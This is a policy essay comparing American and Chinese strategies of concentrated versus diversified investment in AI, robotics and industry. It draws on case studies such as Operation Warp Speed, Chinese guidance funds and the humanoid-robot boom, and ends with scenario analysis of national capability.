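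Chinese leaders also want more autonomous weapons. Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" warfare to mean fighting in which AI helps commanders decide and machines take on more of the combat. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that the country would speed up development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones.

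These statements and displays show what China intends and some of what it has built, but not how many drones its units have or how well they work. Calling the combination of drones with ships and missiles a hedge is therefore an inference. Chinese doctrine describes AI mainly as the next stage in modernising the whole force, which suggests that commanders expect drones to strengthen their ships and missiles, not replace them if they fail.

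The amphibious ship Sichuan, launched in December 2024, has an electromagnetic catapult, and outside analysts infer that China will use it to launch drones. If they are right, those drones will depend on a large ship surviving, so they would be a poor hedge against losing it.

China may have a better hedge that its military did not plan. Its commercial drone industry could presumably switch to military production in a war, though outsiders don't know how quickly. Taiwan is also close to the Chinese mainland, so China could use many shorter-range drones without moving them across an ocean. But an invasion would force China to send large ships across the strait, where American and Taiwanese drones would cost less than the ships they destroyed.

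## Does spreading public money across many firms and technologies work?

Spreading public money has worked best when a government backed different methods, tested them early and stopped paying for the ones that failed. The American vaccine programme of 2020 came close to doing this. China's support for chips, solar panels and electric cars has built strong industries, but much of the money went to firms doing the same thing. Publicly funded makers of humanoid robots are now duplicating one another's work in the same way.

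### Operation Warp Speed

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get a Covid-19 vaccine in months instead of years. Its planners chose candidates by platform, meaning the general technique for building a vaccine, and wanted two on each. If one company failed, another might still succeed with the same technique, and if a whole technique failed, the others would remain. They gave large contracts for six candidates on three platforms.

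| Platform | Candidates | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein | Pfizer–BioNTech; Moderna | Regulators authorised both in December 2020 |
| A harmless virus that carries similar instructions | Johnson & Johnson; AstraZeneca | The first authorised in February 2021; the second never, though other countries used it widely |
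| The viral protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Novavax; Sanofi–GSK | The first authorised in July 2022; the second never |

A fourth platform, using live viruses that can still multiply, dropped out when Merck abandoned its two candidates in January 2021.

The programme's budget had reached about $18 billion by October 2020. The government paid for large-scale manufacturing of most candidates before the trials ended, and would have had to throw away the doses of any that failed. The trials measured similar outcomes, so officials could compare the results.

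In 2020, 1% of a month's American economic output was worth about $18 billion. The programme therefore paid for itself if it brought forward by one month a recovery worth 1% of output, even without counting the lives it saved.

With hindsight, the two messenger RNA vaccines would have been enough to start vaccinating Americans. But nobody had brought a messenger RNA vaccine to market by May 2020, so a planner choosing only one platform then might well have chosen another. The programme also doesn't deserve full credit for the Pfizer vaccine, because Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion advance order but no federal money for development, and would probably have gone ahead anyway.

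Spreading public money across many firms and technologies suits vaccines unusually well, because a trial can show within months whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. Robots and AI models have no equally clear test, so officials would find it harder to know when to stop funding one.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate. It spent about $400 million. Researchers from eight large companies worked on one main approach, logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They designed machines to run these programs on many processors at once.

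The machines worked, but ordinary computers became faster and cheaper every year, and few customers wanted the special ones. Writing down enough rules by hand also proved much harder than expected. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. AI today does need many processors working in parallel, as the project's leaders expected, but it uses a different method from theirs.

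Having eight companies did not protect Japan, because they all used the same method. The ministry had divided the project into three stages, which gave it two natural points to change course. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were attracting new interest by the mid-1980s, and funding a small group to work on them would have been cheap. That group might still have produced nothing useful by 1992, since computers were far too slow for the networks that succeeded later.

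The United States and Britain responded to Japan's announcement with large computing programmes of their own. As in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, one country's bet drew its rivals towards similar work.

### Results of China's guidance funds

China's guidance funds spread money over far more companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced this money in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. Most of it passes through other funds before reaching a company, so they followed the shareholdings through up to four layers. This let them link more than 90% of the money to companies that make products or sell services. They then searched company registrations for terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics" and found 9,623 AI firms with government backing.

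Private investors chose stronger firms. At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed one. But government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023.

Growth from a small base can look more impressive than it is. Suppose a government-backed firm goes from two software products to 12, a rise of 500%, while a privately backed firm goes from six to 30. The second firm's growth rate is lower, at 400%, but it has added 24 products to the first firm's ten. Privately backed firms did finish with more software in total, but government-backed firms produced far more than firms with no investment, which is evidence that officials did not simply waste the money.

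Private investment often followed public investment. Among firms that received both, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think investors treat an official's choice of a particular firm as useful information. Investors may also value a firm's connection to the government, whatever they think of its technology.

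The government funds spread money more widely by place than by technology. They reached poorer inland provinces, where private investors are scarce, but four of the five industries that received the most money were the same for public and private funds. The industry categories are as broad as "software and information technology services", so they can't show whether government funds backed unusual methods within AI. But the overlap suggests that the funds mostly added firms in industries that private investors already favoured.

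The study was not an experiment, so officials may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway. The number of software products doesn't measure their quality, and the databases may over-represent successful deals. Beraja and colleagues warn that more evidence is needed on whether the results justify the cost.

DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, are more critical of guidance funds. They point to corruption, short investment periods and rules that make funds invest locally, and doubt that tighter supervision from Beijing will fix problems built into the funds' design. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* adds the career incentives of local leaders, which can differ from the interests of investors and of Beijing.

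Local investment rules also have a benefit. Beraja and colleagues found that firms backed by a fund from their own region later produced significantly more software than firms backed from elsewhere, though the two groups had looked similar beforehand. Local officials may know which local firms are promising. But a fund that has to invest at home can't back the best firm if it is in another province.

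### When cities copy each other

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to read 3 million Chinese government documents issued between 2000 and 2022, and classified about 770,000 as industrial policies. Cities' choices of industry became more alike over time, and cities that copied pioneering cities' industries often gained little or did worse. Supportive policies brought many new firms into an industry, but their link to productivity was "mixed and tenuous".

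Copying may not fully explain the weak results, because cities that copy also tend to have less administrative capacity and might have done badly with an original policy too. But the pattern fits the theory that a second attempt at the same idea adds less than the first.

Results also varied with the type of support. SCCEI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, a Stanford University summary of the same research, reports that subsidies and cheap land were associated with more new firms and investment, while research support and equity investment were more strongly associated with productivity growth.

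This research also seems to be the source of a widely quoted figure. CSIS writes that 80% of the contest for government support in China takes place at the local level. SCCEI reports that local governments issued roughly 80% of industrial policies and the central government about 13%. Those are shares of documents, not money, so a county's notice about parking for electric cars could count as much as a national subsidy programme. The figure does not show that local governments pay 80% of the cost.

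CSIS also reports that 34% of industries receive support for only one year. *Discounting Chinese Industrial Policy* (Sinclair and Zhang, 2024) gives the same figure for the 53 industries that China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, supported in its announcements from 2008 to 2022. Another 24.5% had support for more than a decade. Local governments could have kept paying after the State Council stopped mentioning an industry, so the 34% figure, too, reflects announcements more than spending.

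An industry with central support in one year had a 36.2% chance of losing it the next. If that risk had stayed the same every year, only about 1% of industries would have kept their support for more than ten years. The real share was far higher, which suggests that Beijing drops many industries quickly and then keeps supporting the rest.

Sinclair and Zhang found that investors marked down the shares of supported companies because they couldn't predict when the support would end. Shares in small supported companies returned 6% to 12% a year more than their risk seemed to justify, which means the companies paid more to raise money. Dropping an industry after a year could be a sign of discipline, but ending support does less damage when companies know in advance what result they have to achieve.

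Economists disagree about the total effect of China's industrial policy. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund study, estimate that it costs about 4% of GDP a year and lowers productivity by about 1.2%, because it draws workers and capital away from better uses. VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* describes newer research that found a gain in productivity from cheap loans between 2009 and 2020. Chinese banks were already lending to the wrong firms, and some of the cheap loans corrected this.

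The two results can both be right, because one covers many kinds of support and the other only credit. Neither measures hedging well, because a backup industry that the country never needs looks like wasted capital in this kind of calculation, just as fire insurance does in a year without a fire.

### Chips, solar panels and electric cars

China set up a national fund for semiconductors in 2014 and has refilled it twice, bringing the total to almost 690 billion yuan. It has bought stakes in chip factories and in suppliers of equipment and materials. Two companies it backed became serious chipmakers, SMIC in processors and YMTC in memory. In 2022 investigators detained the fund's former president and several other managers over suspected corruption. Local governments had failures too. HSMC, a chip company in Wuhan, planned to invest over 100 billion yuan but collapsed before its factory had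 produced a chip for sale.

The chip programme is a hedge against an embargo, but the companies it backs mostly make silicon chips in the established way, and many depend on the same foreign machines. Backing more of them does little to reduce the risk from an embargo.

Solar panels are the clearest example of both success and waste. Chinese factories make more than 80% of the world's panels, and competition between them has made solar power cheap in many countries. By 2024 the world's factories, most of them Chinese, could make roughly twice as many panels as customers were installing. Prices collapsed and the largest producers lost money.

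A government can also lose an alternative technology it has funded if a rival floods the market with the familiar one and prices fall. Nearly all solar panels now use crystalline silicon. Solyndra, an American company with a different design, borrowed about $535 million with a federal guarantee and went bankrupt in 2011 after the price of ordinary panels fell steeply.

Electric cars followed a similar course. The Hinrich Foundation (2025) cites an estimate that China's central government spent $231 billion on them between 2009 and 2023. Most of the early money went to buyers, but some went to carmakers that were losing money. Pekingnology's *How Local China Built the EV Boom* (2026) summarises research by Fengming Lu and Xiao Ma, who give much of the credit to alliances between local governments and private investors. They argue that the industry grew out of local efforts rather than a plan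 made in Beijing.

Tesla began a round of price cuts in 2023, and Chinese carmakers followed. Caixin Global's *China's Surging Auto Sales Mask an Industry in Crisis* (2025) reports that profit per car fell from over 20,000 yuan before 2022 to 14,000 yuan in early 2025. The share of suppliers with rising profits fell from 61% in 2022 to 43% in 2024. According to Asia Business Daily, larger carmakers used 72.2% of their capacity in one recent year, and the rate for all registered carmakers was probably about 50%.

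CSIS writes that total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, but the figure probably describes the whole car industry. *Auto profits continue to rev down in China* (Chen, 2025) puts the industry's 2024 profit at 462.3 billion yuan. If that was 33% lower than in 2017, the 2017 profit was about 690 billion yuan. At the 2017 margin of 8%, this would have required sales of about 8.6 trillion yuan. That is plausible for all cars but impossible for electric ones, which were under 3% of the vehicles sold in China that year.

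The 33% therefore doesn't measure how makers of electric cars fared. Some of the lost profit came from petrol cars losing buyers to electric ones, which was the policy's aim. The industry is still in trouble, though, with a margin of 4.1% for 2025 and only 1.8% that December, according to Gasgoo's *Monthly profit margin falls to 1.8%* (2026).

Price wars are less wasteful if the aim is cheap production. Dozens of similar car companies can force each other to cut costs, and buyers benefit. But price wars are a poor way to find out whether a different kind of car or battery would work better, because a company struggling to survive has little money for experiments.

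### The crowd of humanoid-robot makers

In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots. She warned that the market could fill up with near-identical products and promised standards and clearer rules for entering and leaving the industry.

The first standards, released in early 2026, cover parts, whole robots, safety and uses. ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026) quotes Wang Zhongyuan, the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as saying that companies record and label robot data in different ways, so developers have to repeat each other's work. A shared data format would let developers avoid this repetition without forcing them to build the same robot.

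Governments kept spending anyway. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) examined nearly 1,000 public purchases and found that state bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Shenzhen's target is more than 1,200 companies in embodied AI by 2027. A new factory in Beijing is meant to make 500,000 robots a year by 2030, although worldwide sales of humanoids were only about 20,000 in 2025.

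The robots are not ready for such numbers. At a government-funded training centre in southern China, a novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement from a robot, and an experienced trainer may need 50. Staff told Reuters that the centre has no clear path to profit. China's solar and car industries were already mature when the state expanded them, but nobody yet knows whether a humanoid is the right shape for most factory work.

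Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute defends some of the waste as "part of the discovery mechanism", because officials can't know in advance which companies will succeed. Her argument is much stronger for early research, where each failure is cheap and may teach something, than for a factory, which costs far more and mostly shows whether a company can build a robot it has already designed.

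On 28 August 2026 Li Chao warned local governments and companies again, this time against blind imitation. According to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026), she also promised support for several technical pathways, including world models and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The theory of parallel paths likewise recommends fewer copies and more methods. But a mayor who wants a local champion gives more weight to a target for new companies than to the NDRC's warning.

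Financial regulators had more direct power. Shares in Unitree rose 460% on their first day of trading in August, then lost about half their peak value. The securities regulator told banks informally that humanoid companies would need healthy finances and useful inventions before they could list, according to Mint's *Chinese Regulators Seek Higher Bar for Humanoid-Robotics Listings*. The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026) reports that officials also doubted whether sales to state-backed projects reflected real demand. Industrial customers provided less than 10% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

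At least 29 Chinese robot companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped work since the start of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026). The count includes makers of swimming-pool cleaners and other machines, so it is not evidence that there are fewer humanoid robot makers. The state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology expects a first shakeout of companies within two to three years, according to 世界新聞網's *中國機器人行業冰火兩重天 一邊排隊IPO一邊破產* (2026).

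Yinghe Robotics, one of the 29, was a weak company that failed slowly. It raised about 800 million yuan and took on a project worth almost 90 million to automate a light-bulb factory. *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026) reports that the customer still hadn't accepted the work two years after it was due, and that a court ordered Yinghe to repay 26.9 million yuan and remove its equipment. The dispute reached court in late 2023, but Yinghe did not enter bankruptcy until 2026. Its backers included ByteDance, so private investors can also be slow to stop backing a weak company.

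### Small tests and the decision to stop

Suppose a province backs ten robot makers. Bringing each one to a trial in a real factory costs 100 million yuan, building its production line costs another 900 million, and each has a 20% chance of passing the trial. Funding all ten through both stages costs 10 billion yuan. Building production lines only for the companies that pass brings the total down to 2.8 billion on average, a saving of 7.2 billion. The chance that at least one company passes is 89% either way.

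Stopping saves money, but it can't make any of the projects succeed if they all rely on the same bad idea. If all ten robots used the same kind of software, the province's chance of success could not exceed the chance that that kind of software is good enough for factory work, however many companies it backed. A country whose laboratories share one method faces the same limit.

American research grants provide some evidence that small early tests are good value. In 2017 the economist Sabrina Howell compared small companies that officials had ranked just above the cut-off for a Department of Energy grant with those ranked just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, and led to more patents and revenue. A second grant of about $1 million did much less.

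Howell concluded that the first grant helped mainly because it paid for a prototype, which gave investors something to judge. Her results fit Nelson's case for cheap prototypes. But they come from small energy companies, and a robot that must work reliably for years may need a much more expensive test.

Fang and colleagues found that about 21% of Chinese industrial policies encourage pilot projects, but only 2% explicitly allow for mistakes. An official who expects blame for a failed project has a reason to keep it going until they are promoted to another city. Cities are more likely to switch industries after a change of party secretary or mayor, and officials who move between cities tend to choose the same industries again. A project can therefore end because its sponsor left, even if it was working.

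China's new five-year plan tries to restrain local governments by setting national rules for subsidies, public purchasing and competition, according to DiPippo and colleagues. These rules should make it harder for a province to protect a failing company from better ones elsewhere. But DiPippo and colleagues warn that central control may also suppress the local experiments behind many of the country's earlier gains.

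Tighter finance carries a similar risk, because a company working on an unproven method has no sales to show and may close before the makers of dancing robots do. Public money would do more good funding that company's next test than another factory.

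## What do concentrated and spread bets do to the balance of national capability?

In late 2026 the United States has the best AI models, probably by four to nine months, and most of the world's computing power for AI. China has about five times as many factory robots and is installing new ones nine times as fast. Which country is stronger overall depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI turns into factories, weapons and wealth.

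### The American lead in models and computing power

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap between Chinese and American AI models seemed to be closing in the first half of 2026. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. That July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according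 to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

By late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that a recent change in the index's mix of tests had lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat, but reports that they could now fall as much as nine months behind. Two American decisions help explain the lag by making fast following harder. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres in other Asian countries that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American laboratories made their models harder to distil.

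On some measures, the best Chinese and American models are almost equal. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's October comparison of their scores on a set of tests called LiveBench. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best American one 83.4, a gap of 3%. A test on which all the leading models do well can't show large differences between them.

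The gap was far wider on a harder task. In July the British institute and its American counterpart tested how well models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores reflect what a government could do with the models rather than what an ordinary customer could.

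Chinese developers may also score well on familiar tests by focusing on fewer skills. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says Zhipu's model of that name is probably narrower than the best American models, and notes that Zhipu's flagship models have handled only text. The Chrome test is probably a better guide to national power than LiveBench, because a small advantage on routine questions matters less than being able to do something a rival can't.

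China has more laboratories near the top. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Having many companies protects China if any one of them fails, but they all compete for the same scarce chips. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models in China and thinks the industry might not make a profit until 2030.

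The American lead in computing power is much larger. Segal put the United States at about 75% of the world's total computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China at 15%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

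Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios shows that Nvidia's lead in total output of computing power will fall from about 200 to one to about 100 to one. Chinese laboratories also use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier or rent abroad, so the gap between the two countries is much smaller than the gap between the two companies.

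### Robots and everyday use

China's advantage is clearest in its factories. In 2024 they had 2,027,200 robots in operation, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. In 2025 China installed about nine times as many new robots as the United States. Even if neither country scrapped any old ones, China's total would have grown from 5.1 to about 5.5 times the American total. Chinese manufacturers made 55% of the robots installed in China that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

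Counting robots per worker reverses the ranking. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas IFR reports* gives the United States 307 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees and China 166. Combined with the total robot counts, these figures imply that China has about 122 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million. Robots per worker better measures how automated a typical factory is, while the total number better indicates how much a country could make in a long war. China's density rose by 17% in a year, and at that rate would pass today's American level in about four years.

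Nearly all of these machines are ordinary industrial robots, so the totals are little help in judging which country has better robot "brains". Nobody seems to have tested American and Chinese brains on the same tasks, and companies' published success rates come from tasks they chose themselves. Buyers took only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian report on the federation's data. Many were bought to collect training data, and carmakers trying out humanoids typically use fewer than ten. Unitree's tests of GPT-6 on its robots suggest that American models may be ahead in reasoning and planning, but don't show which country's robots move better.

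Surveys of AI use are no clearer. The table combines three that CSIS compared.

| Survey | What it measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Overall use of AI | 57% | 56% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | People who use AI regularly for work | 15% | 25% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | People who use AI for both work and personal purposes | 42% | 31% |
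| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | The same, as a number of people | 57.9 million | 150.4 million |

McKinsey's figures are for North America and Greater China. In the SAS survey, a company counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI. This may help explain why Chinese organisations look far ahead in that survey while Chinese people look far behind in Microsoft's data. American use also includes some Chinese models, such as Qwen at Airbnb.

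### How the critics' forecast turned out

The American bet would look much worse if language models couldn't reason, as critics claimed in early 2025. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's model, Claude. A computer can check the proof step by step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

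A more careful version of the criticism has held up better. *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) describes critics who thought that current methods lacked the sophistication to surpass human intelligence. Those methods have since changed. Developers used to use most of their computing power for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now use much more for post-training, in which it practises tasks and learns from the results.

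Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Pre-training may not have shrunk in absolute terms. If total computing power rose tenfold, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one. Critics of scaling had a point if they meant that larger text predictors alone would not be enough. But the companies that had bet on scaling found the remedy themselves, using similar networks and the same chips, so the United States did not need a separate technical path.

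Zheng Qinghua's complaint that language models can't detect their own errors is still partly valid. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that recent models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Visual perception is another weak point. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly, and perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Physical work is probably the largest gap, since robots can still need hundreds of demonstrations to learn one movement.

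Embodied AI remains a sensible hedge in case language models keep improving but can't do physical work, because the skills it needs most are seeing and handling objects. However, the main reason some Chinese scientists gave for pursuing it no longer holds.

CNAS wanted Washington to speed up frontier models and other uses of AI "in equal measure", including narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It recommended this because nobody could be sure how far frontier models would go, so its advice did not depend on the critics being right. But given how well frontier models have done, spending equally on both would have been an expensive hedge.

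### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman built their framework of three questions and eight worlds so that policy would not have to depend on one forecast. Washington's priorities differ in each world.

| World | Superintelligence within reach? | Copying | China | Main American priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | An all-out push, tight security, perhaps a pact to limit development |
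| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protecting the lead and using it to slow down for safety |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Staying at the frontier while strengthening cyber and biological defences |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Using a brief lead well and investing in robots and manufacturing |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Steady research, industrial policy and rapid adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Medicine, education, industry and safe systems for partners |
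| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spreading American systems abroad, some of them open |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Making American systems the default abroad, as in the contest over 5G |

Policymakers begin by choosing a base case, the world they think most likely, and checking whether each policy makes sense in it. Then they look at the worlds in which the United States has the most to lose, such as World One, even if those seem unlikely. A good strategy fits the base case and still works tolerably in the dangerous worlds. Sullivan and Feldman therefore ask which policies work in several worlds, which the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing.

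No-regrets moves, such as investing in electricity and skilled people, pass these tests easily, but merging the leading laboratories into one national project does not. A merger might make sense in World One, but Sullivan and Feldman see little security value in a single champion if rivals can quickly copy what it builds. The merger would also be hard to undo, because a government can't easily recreate the separate companies.

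A policy can be easy to repeal and still have lasting effects. Washington could lift its chip controls in a day, but Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive, argues in an Asia Society essay that denying chips to China speeds up its work on domestic ones, and China would hardly abandon a working chip industry just because American chips were on sale again. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Publishing is attractive in World Seven, where American systems need to spread quickly, and dangerous in World One, where secrecy protects the lead.

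The framework has no way to settle which world is most likely, so two people can apply it correctly and still disagree. It also treats AI as one technology. None of its three questions is about whether language models, world models or something else will get furthest, so a government could prepare for all eight worlds and still back only one technical path. Sullivan and Feldman do, however, want basic research to explore new approaches.

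### Two opposite worlds

Worlds One and Eight differ on every question, so comparing them makes it easier to see what each kind of portfolio achieves. Suppose a country can spend 100 units a year. A concentrated plan puts 90 into frontier AI and 10 into physical capacity, such as factories, robots and shipyards. A spread plan puts 40 into frontier AI and 60 into physical capacity. If superintelligence is possible, a country needs to spend 270 units on frontier AI to reach it.

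In World One, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard, and a rival with the same budget follows the concentrated plan and reaches superintelligence in three years. A country that also concentrates gets there at the same time, but one that spreads its money takes six years and nine months, leaving the rival as the only one with superintelligence for almost four years.

After three years the spreading country has more physical capacity, 180 units to the rival's 30. But the rival can now move its whole budget into physical capacity. If it does, both countries will have spent 270 units on AI and 405 on physical capacity by the time the spreading country reaches superintelligence. The rival will have had superintelligence for much longer, so the concentrated plan wins, as long as spending turns into factories immediately.

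In **World Eight**, superintelligence is out of reach, copying is easy, and the rival is not racing. Suppose AI progress levels off after three years and copying the best models costs a tenth as much as developing them. The concentrated plan spends 270 units on AI and 30 on physical capacity. It produces the best models, but the rival matches them for 27 units. The spread plan spends 120 units on AI, more than enough to copy the same models, and 180 on physical capacity.

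Some of the extra AI spending is still useful, because data centres can run models for hospitals and factories. If a third of frontier spending bought this kind of capacity, the spread plan would still have far more useful units, with 220 compared with 120 for the concentrated plan.

A country that doesn't know which of the two worlds it is in has to weigh how bad each mistake would be. If falling behind in World One would do nine times as much harm as lacking factories in World Eight, concentrating is better whenever the chance of being in World One is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chance has to be above 50%. So people who agree about the odds can still disagree about the best portfolio if they disagree about how decisive an AI lead would be.

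### Can physical capacity wait?

Levite and Platias dispute the assumption that money can quickly be turned into factories. They write that digital and physical power "operate on different clocks". AI may help engineers design a better submarine, but building it still requires a shipyard, and an industrial base takes decades to develop. They conclude that the United States is making a riskier bet than China.

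Suppose a shipyard takes ten years to become productive. A country with a spread plan starts one now, and its rival starts one three years later, once it has superintelligence. The rival's yard will be ready first only if AI cuts the ten years to less than seven. Superintelligence might well do that by speeding up design, planning and permits, but building the yard would still take workers or robots, steel and electricity.

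The AI leader would find it harder to catch up in robots. If China's stock of robots grew by 15% a year, the United States would have to double its own every year to catch up in about three years. It would have to install about 394,000 robots in the first year, ten times as many as it did in 2025, and about 787,000 in the second, more than the whole world installed in 2025. Better AI would help factories use robots, but American companies would also have to make or import the machines, and China is the largest producer.

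Levite and Platias also think the United States won the Cold War by producing new advantages over four decades, not through any single breakthrough such as the Apollo moon landings. But Apollo was a concentrated bet, and the country could make it because it already had strong factories and universities. The lesson may be to keep a broad base under a large bet, and today's American economy is still far broader than AI.

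They concede that China's approach risks misallocation, overcapacity and political rigidity. But so much of China's larger strategy depends on scarce chips that they overstate its resilience when they write that failure in one technology would not undermine it.

### The argument about a decisive lead

However, a lead in AI could reinforce itself. Once AI can do much of the work of AI research, a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner. Segal thinks this could widen the gap between the AI powers and everyone else. The same process could also put one of the two powers far ahead of the other. A hedge in batteries or ships would then be of little use against a rival that could defeat the weaker power's cyber defences and design better weapons.

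A lead of a few months matters more when AI progresses faster. If AI's capability doubled once a year, a seven-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubled every three and a half months, they would be four times as capable, and if it doubled every month, 128 times. So if progress speeds up, the gap in capability could grow much larger even if the lead in months stays the same.

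Sullivan and Feldman treat the possibility that a self-improving lead becomes impossible to catch as an extreme case, not their starting assumption. Graylin doubts it would happen. He points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that software is much harder to guard than bomb material. His estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to two or three months now looks too low, and the wider gap in late 2026 weakens his claim that denying chips to China doesn't work. His broader point that no single threshold ends the contest is still plausible.

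Graylin's most useful evidence concerns how slowly governments adopt AI, a delay that could cancel out a very large lead in a fast-moving race. Approving a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months, and planners reportedly used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran. If a country led by seven months but its military used a model that old, an enemy that immediately adopted its own best model would have a system 13 months more advanced.

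For a decisive lead, AI has to speed up its own development, rivals have to be unable to copy it, and the leader has to put it to use in time. If each of these has an even chance and they are independent, the probability of a decisive lead is 12.5%. That is above the 10% at which concentrating became the better choice in the example where losing the race did nine times as much harm, so even a sceptic about superintelligence could favour a concentrated bet. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can itself raise the chance of a disaster that both sides would suffer, which is a reason for caution.

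### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides American thinking into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will keep a lasting, probably permanent advantage. They would spend heavily on data centres and training even if it meant scrapping a new fighter aircraft or submarine. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another and would concentrate on running existing models cheaply and widely. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and would spend more on ships and missiles.

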